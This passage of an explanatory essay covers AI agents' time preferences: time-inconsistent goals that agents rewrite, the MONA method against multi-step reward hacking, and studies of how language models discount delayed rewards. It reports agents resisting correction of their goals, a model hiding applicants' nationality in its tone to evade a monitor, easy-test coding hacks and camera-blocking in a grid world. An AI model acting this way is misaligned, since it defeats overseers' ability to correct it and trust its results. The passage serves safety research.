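Everitt and colleagues assume a single constant discount factor, so the agent ranks dated outcomes the same way at every step. For such an agent, keeping the wording of its goal and keeping the outcomes it favours come to the same thing. The rolling program has to choose between them. If it keeps the words "the next three steps", they will refer to different steps later. If it wants its later versions to work for what it values now, it has to replace the words with step numbers. The reasoning that makes a realistic agent preserve a consistent goal therefore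 makes it rewrite an inconsistent one:

1. A realistic agent prefers whichever successor it expects to do best by its present weights.
2. If its weights are inconsistent, then in some environments a successor that follows the same rule will do worse by those weights than a successor that attaches them permanently to dates.
3. So in those environments the agent prefers the successor with the dated goal, if the change costs little enough.
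4. That successor is time-consistent, so it has no similar reason to change its goal again.

Step 4 is the reason to expect the replacement to last. The two friends who had to share a reward could use the same remedy.

The new goal can differ greatly from the old one in practice. The rolling program's successor gives no weight to anything after step 2, so its goal doesn't determine what it should do then. A very impatient program with hyperbolic weights of 1/(1 + d), by contrast, can create a patient successor. At every step, the original program gives a reward one step away half the weight of an immediate one. But if it attaches its step-0 weights to dates, then at step 1,000 its successor will give a reward one step away more than 99.9 per cent of the weight of an immediate one.

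Designers may also want "now" in an agent's goal to keep updating as time passes. Suppose an assistant's goal is to do whatever its user currently wants. If the assistant judges the future by Monday's wishes, it has a reason on Monday to stop itself from switching to Tuesday's. Everitt and colleagues point out a similar problem with realistic agents. Such an agent will resist designers who try to correct a badly specified utility function, and an agent whose utility function changes as it learns will want to turn itself into one that doesn't learn.

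### Goals that refer to the agent itself

Wei Dai's post *Where do selfish values come from?* describes a similar instability in goals that depend on who the agent is. A designer could make an agent selfish by defining its goal in terms of its own perceptions, or by writing a detailed description of that particular agent into a permanent goal. The designer could also have the agent start by caring about everyone and then, with each observation, stop caring about anyone who hasn't made the same observation.

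Dai argues that only the permanent description is reflectively consistent, meaning that the agent has no reason to change how it decides. He tests the designs with counterfactual mugging, in which a reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, the predictor asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, the predictor pays the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid after tails. Before the toss, a disposition to pay is worth $4,950 on average. After tails, paying only costs money, so an agent that has stopped caring about the other outcome refuses. Such an agent would do better on average if it rewrote itself before the toss so that it would pay.

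One reply to the post objects that Dai uses "selfish" to mean something like not caring about what would have happened otherwise. In the ordinary sense, an agent can be selfish just by caring about one particular individual, and that goal can be stable. So the argument doesn't predict that selfish machines would rewrite themselves to be unselfish. At most they would replace "me" with a permanent description of the individual it now refers to, which serves the same purpose as step numbers in the dated goal. Dai suggests that people may have gone through something like this, starting with unstable selfish values and later modifying themselves.

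### When the goal would stay as it is

An agent has a reason to prevent its own change of mind only if it foresees that change. The rolling program that never collects always calculates as if its later steps will carry out the present plan, so it calculates no benefit from rewriting anything. An agent that foresees the problem may still have little to gain. If the rolling program predicts that it will collect at step 2 anyway, a new goal adds nothing. If it predicts that it will collect 1 at step 0, a new goal adds 2, so it would give up no more than 2 to make the change.

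The argument also doesn't apply to a hedonistic agent, because such an agent doesn't judge the future by its present goal. It would rather adopt a goal that any outcome would satisfy than protect the goal it has now.

Designers could instead try to remove the motive. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, argues that an agent still acquiring its values can have reason, given its current values, to manipulate which ones it acquires. He describes an "indifferent" agent that avoids this problem. One way to make an agent indifferent is to credit it, whenever its goal changes, with exactly what it expects to lose by the change. The rolling program would then have no reason to fix its goal at step 0. But it would still never collect, because the credit doesn't change what the new goal leads it to do.

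Finally, the agent's horizon has to extend beyond when the change takes effect. An agent that values only the present step's reward is indifferent to what its successor does, so it won't rewrite its goal to protect later rewards. It won't resist a rewrite either, and might accept one for a tiny immediate reward. It also doesn't procrastinate. In the example, it collects 1 at step 0 because waiting brings nothing it values.

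### Short horizons as a safety measure

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) propose, in *MONA*, training AI systems with a one-step horizon to prevent multi-step reward hacking. Reward hacking means getting a high reward in a way that the designers wouldn't want if they understood it. A multi-step hack needs at least two steps, none of which is enough alone. For example, a program might write the tests that will grade its code and then write the code. It can get a high score by writing correct but very easy tests and then code that does little more than pass them. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the reward for the code also reinforces the choice of tests, so the program learns to prepare the hack.

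Developers usually change the reward when they notice such behaviour. That stops working if the system's strategies become too sophisticated for people to recognize as bad. MONA (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval) is meant to work even then. It trains the system to choose each action to maximize the sum of two rewards, one for the action's immediate result and one for an overseer's judgment of how useful the action will be later. Rewards from later steps do not influence earlier choices.

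The collecting program shows how approval can replace foresight. Suppose an overseer thinks step 4 is a good time to collect. She gives the program 5 points for waiting at each step before then, and none for waiting from step 4 on. At step 3 the program compares 4 points for collecting with 5 for waiting, so it waits. At step 4 it compares 5 with 0 and collects. It has carried out a five-step plan that the overseer understood, without ever valuing anything beyond the present step.

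Farquhar and colleagues prove that a system trained this way has no incentive to control later states or rewards. It still has an incentive to influence the approval for its current action, for instance by making a poor action look promising to the overseer.

### What the experiments found

The MONA paper compares its method with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings, using the same rewards for both. In the coding task, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash learned to write tests and then code. With ordinary training, it learned to write easy tests. Its measured reward was higher than with MONA, but its code did worse on good tests it had not seen.

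In another task, the same kind of model first rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the rewritten text. Farquhar and colleagues constructed the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the sign of the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70 per cent of the time. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. With ordinary training, the model learned to encode nationality in its tone. It described an English applicant's finances more harshly than those of an otherwise identical Welsh applicant, then rejected the English one. Changing only the nationality on the application greatly reduced the model's score, which showed that its decisions depended on nationality. With MONA, the model scored about as well as it could without using nationality, and changing the nationality made little difference.

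The penalty didn't cause the model to learn this code. In one run the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalizing them, and the ordinarily trained model still hid the information. They suspect it already tended to avoid mentioning nationality before this training.

The third setting, a simple grid world called Camera Dropbox, allowed longer plans. The agent is supposed to push one box into a hole, after which a camera detects the box and ends the game. It can earn more by blocking the camera with a box and then pushing two boxes into the hole. With a one-step horizon and accurate approval, the agent behaved as intended, but with longer horizons it learned to block the camera. When the approval was noisy, the agent needed a longer horizon to complete the task at all, so the safest horizon wasn't always the most useful one. Even with a lot of noise, there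 was a horizon at which the agent did well without blocking the camera.

The intermediate horizons in this experiment are rolling. The agent gives full value to rewards over the next few steps, and approval at the end of that stretch stands in for everything later. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the agent's present choice can then depend on what it will do in those steps, with effects that are hard to predict. An agent with a ten-step horizon can therefore have some of the reasons to influence its later selves that the rolling program had, while a one-step horizon leaves it with none.

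### Approval that depends on results

The protection depends on how the overseer decides what to approve. In one version of the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues had a frozen copy of the model make the loan decision, and used the resulting score as approval for the rewritten application. The system learned to encode nationality again, because the frozen model responded to the tone of the text. Its horizon was still one step, but the approval now depended on the results of later steps. An overseer who lets the whole plan run and approves whatever scores well has recreated ordinary reinforcement learning.

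So the overseer has to judge actions by whether they seem useful to her in advance. This takes a lot of work if a person judges every action, and later research has begun to test substitutes that need less human effort. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) replaced perfect approval with simple classifiers trained to predict whether an action would lead to the intended behaviour or to cheating. The table compares its best result with figures from the MONA team's released data.

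| Training | Cheated | Did the task as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with perfect approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The last row is weak evidence that learned approval is safe. An agent that usually fails at the task has little chance to cheat at it, and Heath suggests that the classifiers may have been too poor to teach it any coherent behaviour. He trained these agents for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, and did most of the runs only once. Longer training could make the agents competent or bring the cheating back.

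MONA also doesn't prevent hacks that take a single step. In the coding task, a model could write code that recognizes each test and returns the expected answer. Farquhar and colleagues think such hacks are usually easier to detect, if designers keep each step small enough to evaluate. The method lowers performance as well, because a system trained this way won't learn good strategies that its overseer doesn't recognize as good. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo made a move against Lee Sedol that experts at first took for a blunder and later considered brilliant, and MONA would probably not have taught it that move. Because of this loss in performance, Farquhar and colleagues didn't recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, which they thought people could still monitor and correct.

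Training a system with a one-step horizon also doesn't guarantee that it will value only the present step. Language models learn to write coherent paragraphs even though their initial training rewards them for predicting one word at a time. Farquhar and colleagues warn that if developers give a model a lasting character, it might pursue hacks that its training never encouraged. Unlike a one-step agent, such a model could have reasons to influence its successors if it had longer-term goals.

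## What language models choose between sooner and later rewards

The designer of a simple agent can choose how much weight the agent gives to rewards at different times. A language model's attitude to time, if it has one, is instead a by-product of training on text and people's ratings, so researchers estimate it from the model's choices, much as economists estimate students' attitudes from the choices students make.

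### A choice with a deadline

In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) gave 30 models the same investment choice. One option pays $20,000 in six months, and the other pays $100,000, $300,000 or $500,000 in ten years. Most prompts also give a time horizon and ask for the option with the greatest benefit within it. If the horizon is two years, only the $20,000 arrives in time.

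Each prompt gave one of nine horizons, from one month to 50 years, or none. The researchers combined these ten versions with the three larger sums, eight descriptions of the situation, two styles of label and both orders of the options, which makes 960 prompts per model. They judged coherence by the answers at horizons of one, two and five years, where the sooner option meets the deadline and the ten-year option misses it. The table gives the percentage of answers that chose the ten-year option.

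| Model | 1 year | 2 years | 5 years | 10 years | No deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 55 | 82 | 92 | 100 | 99 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | 47 | 50 | 53 | 100 | 96 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 100 | 88 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 94 |

Rios-Sialer and colleagues most closely studied the model in the second row, a small one from July 2025. It chose the option that missed the deadline about half the time because it mostly picked whichever option came first. When the researchers swapped the order, its answer changed in at least 94 per cent of cases. Several frontier models, including the Claude models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and GPT-5.4, chose coherently in 95 to 100 per cent of cases. Their developers have since released newer models.

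Rios-Sialer and colleagues suspect that the Claude models follow a crude rule, "under ten years, take the short-term option", instead of working out which payment will arrive. Their evidence is that two of them, Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6, choose largely by the order of the options at longer horizons. But the larger sum always arrives after exactly ten years, so a model that reasoned perfectly would also switch at ten years. Moving that payment to year four would distinguish the two explanations.

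Taking the $20,000 to meet a deadline isn't a sign of impatience, since a temporally neutral adviser would do the same if nothing after the second year counted. Only the prompts without a deadline test time preference, and they reveal little about it. Receiving $100,000 nine and a half years after $20,000 is equivalent to a return of about 18 per cent a year, so even someone who discounts money quite heavily should wait. Some of the averages are also misleading because they hide the effect of the order in which the options were listed. Haiku 4.5 chose the later payment 62 per cent of the time overall, but 100 per cent of the time when it was listed second and 23 per cent when it was listed first.

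### Two discount rates for one model

The same researchers gave several models a standard questionnaire with 27 choices between money today and more money later. They fitted the answers with a hyperbolic formula that weights money received after D days by 1/(1 + kD), so a higher k means more impatience.

| Who answered | k | Value today of $100 in 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, a Gemini model and a Claude model | 0.0016 | $95 |
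| Qwen3-4B | 0.0025 | $93 |
| People in an earlier study | 0.013 | $72 |
| Heroin patients in the same study | 0.025 | $57 |

On these figures, the models discount money five to eight times less steeply than ordinary people do. But the researchers also varied the later payment in each question, up to 20 times the immediate one, to find the amount at which the model changed its choice. Qwen3-4B did so on 26 of the 27 questions, and its median k was 0.018, higher than the human figure. The two aren't directly comparable, because the human figure comes from the questionnaire, but the model's own rate was seven times as high with this method as with the first.

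Asking for reasons made the answers stranger. When Qwen3-4B had to explain itself first, it switched on only ten questions. It chose $31 today over $620 in a week, giving as its reason that the money would be available immediately. Answering as a heroin patient, it took $47 today over $924 in 160 days but waited for $925, even though it gave almost the same argument for taking the money now both times. Neither answer seems to result from a settled discount rate.

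### The shape of the curve

Other researchers have looked for the steep early drop in the value of delayed rewards that many people show. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) compared $1,000 now with various sums one to 60 months later, and found that a hyperbolic curve fitted the choices of GPT-4o, a model from 2024. It also reports that more capable models have curves closer to a hyperbolic one. *LLM economicus?* (Ross, Kim and Lo, 2024) fitted the same kind of curve to choices with delays of up to 50 years, but concluded that the models' choices about time were much more irrational than rational.

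*Sparks of Rationality* (2026) reports how often models chose a later payment as its size and delay varied. For most of the models, including several that reason before answering, the fitted results didn't show the expected pattern of waiting more often for a larger premium and less often when the delay was longer. The language of the prompt also made a difference in *Can LLMs Capture Human Preferences?* (2023), where an early GPT model was more patient in languages whose grammar makes less use of a future tense.

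Even a reliable curve would not show whether a model's preferences are inconsistent over time. *Artificial Finance* (2025) describes how to estimate the quasi-hyperbolic weights β and δ from two answers. Suppose a model requires $125 in one year, or $200 in ten, to give up $100 today. Then 100 = βδ × 125 and 100 = βδ¹⁰ × 200, so δ is about 0.95 and β about 0.84. The paper treats any β between 0 and 1 as a sign of time-inconsistent preferences. But Halevy's students showed that, for people, answers given in one session don't establish time inconsistency.

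The inference is stronger for a language model. If its parameters don't change, and its prompts describe delays and contain no date or record of earlier conversations, it will answer "$100 today or $120 in a week?" with the same probabilities on Monday as on Tuesday. It therefore satisfies time invariance automatically. If it prefers $100 today to $120 in a week, but $120 in 14 weeks to $100 in 13, its ranking of those last two payments will reverse as they approach. If the prompt includes the date, however, the model might discount payments by their calendar dates instead of their delays.

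### Changing the preference from inside

Rios-Sialer and colleagues also tried to make Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 more or less patient by changing its activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes text. They recorded the activations for 300 pairs of answers, each with one answer about an immediate concern and one about a long-term concern, and took the average difference between the two. They then added a multiple of that difference to the model's activations while it answered new questions.

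At the best setting, the odds of the long-term answer relative to the short-term one rose by a factor of about 3.4 on 20 questions. Subtracting the difference pushed the model's advice towards urgent, immediate measures. Stronger changes made its text incoherent. The researchers could best distinguish short-term from long-term answers at layer 26, where they were 99.2 per cent accurate, but changing the activations there had much less effect than changing them four to seven layers earlier.

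In *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Mráz and Shenk (2026) used a similar method on the larger Qwen3-32B, a 2025 model, and tested how it affected advice about money. A user asks whether to take one sum now or another after a delay. Across delays from an hour to ten years, the unmodified model recommended waiting once the later sum was on average about 2.67 times the immediate one. The strongest steering towards the short term raised this ratio to 8.34, and the strongest steering towards the long term lowered it to 1.12. Changes of the same size in a random direction had smaller and less consistent effects.

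These results show that researchers can change a model's answers about time, but not that they have isolated its time preference. In one of the training pairs, the short-term answer is about containing the damage after a system failure and the long-term answer is about redesigning the system. These answers differ in abstraction and urgency as well as delay, and Mráz and Shenk warn that their direction may contain such features. Shenk is an author of both papers, so the papers are not fully independent. Rios-Sialer and colleagues didn't test whether their intervention stops the small model from missing deadlines.

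### Advice about money and goals of one's own

Most of these questions concern someone else's money. *EconEvals* (2025), for example, explicitly asks the model to choose for a user between $100 now and another sum later. A model that recommends the $100 may be giving cautious advice to someone it knows nothing about, and it could still be completely neutral about the timing of well-being.

Questions that address the model as "you" are not much better, because it can't spend the money. Its answer may describe what a typical person would say, or what the character it has been told to play would say. When Rios-Sialer and colleagues told Qwen3-8B to answer as a heroin patient and explain its reasons, it chose to wait on 22 of the 27 questions and talked about recovery, although real heroin patients are less willing to wait than other people. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon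 Assistance* (Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues, 2025) found that the 2025 models DeepSeek-Reasoner and grok-3-mini chose later payments when the prompt told them to be future-oriented. This shows that the models can follow such an instruction, but not what they would pursue without one.

A time preference that guides a model's own actions would have to show in what the model does during a task. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026) reports the closest experiment, adapted from the test in which a child can eat one marshmallow now or wait for two. At each of 20 steps, a model either waited or claimed a reward of 1, which ended the episode. If it waited to the end, it received 2. Eight models, dating from early 2024 to 2025, claimed early in about one in six of 84,540 episodes.

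Ordinary near bias doesn't explain this pattern well, even though it looks like impatience. Suppose a model gives a reward d steps away a weight w(d), which falls as d grows, and uses the same weights at every step. With d steps left, it waits if 2 × w(d) is greater than 1. Because w(d) grows as the end approaches, waiting becomes more attractive, so the model would claim at the first step or never. In the experiment, models claimed at the first step in only about 6 per cent of episodes, so most early claims came after it. A chance of about 0.6 per cent of claiming at each later step would be enough to produce them.

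Some prompts in the experiment also gave the model a role, such as a child or an older person, or told it that it craved marshmallows. When models claimed the reward early, those playing a child gave impulse or craving as their reason 54 per cent of the time, while those playing an older person gave a weighing of costs and benefits 64 per cent of the time. Bogdanov and colleagues sensibly treat these explanations as text to analyse, not as a record of what caused the choice.

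### A test in which the present moves

To test for a centered preference, a researcher could keep two dated rewards fixed and change only the current date stated in the prompt. Suppose the options are $100 on 1 June and $120 on 8 June, both certain. The table shows what four kinds of agent would choose.

| Agent's time weights | If today is 1 March | If today is 1 June |
|---|---|---|
| The same for every day | $120 | $120 |
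| Falling by 2% a day | $120 | $120 |
| Hyperbolic, 1/(1 + 0.05d) | $120 | $100 |
| Full weight for the next 95 days, then none | $100 | $120 |

A reversal in either direction would be evidence of a centered preference, and the direction would help identify it. The hyperbolic agent becomes impatient when the first reward is imminent. The agent with a 95-day horizon becomes more patient, because on 1 March the second reward is still beyond its horizon. The test can't detect exponential weights, because they never cause a reversal.

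The researcher would have to ask each question in a fresh conversation, present the options in both orders and repeat the question often enough to tell a reversal from random variation. She would also need to shift all the dates by a few months, in case the model favours June whatever the current date. To learn about the model's own goals, she would replace the money with something that affects its success at a task and have a clock in the task supply the date.

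None of the studies discussed here changed the time at which the model chooses. The closest is *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024), which offers a choice between a smaller immediate reward and a larger later one, then moves both rewards far into the future. This tests stationarity, because the reward dates change while the time of choice stays the same.

None of these studies tested models for future bias either. If a model were told that it had either done ten tedious jobs already or had one still to do, and it said it hoped the ten were done, that would prove little, because models learn from text by people who are glad when their chores are over. Watching an agent ignore past burdens wouldn't help either, because even a temporally neutral agent has no reason to consider burdens it can't change when it decides what to do next. The agent would need a choice like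 Tim's, in which refusing a small burden now means having borne a larger one before.
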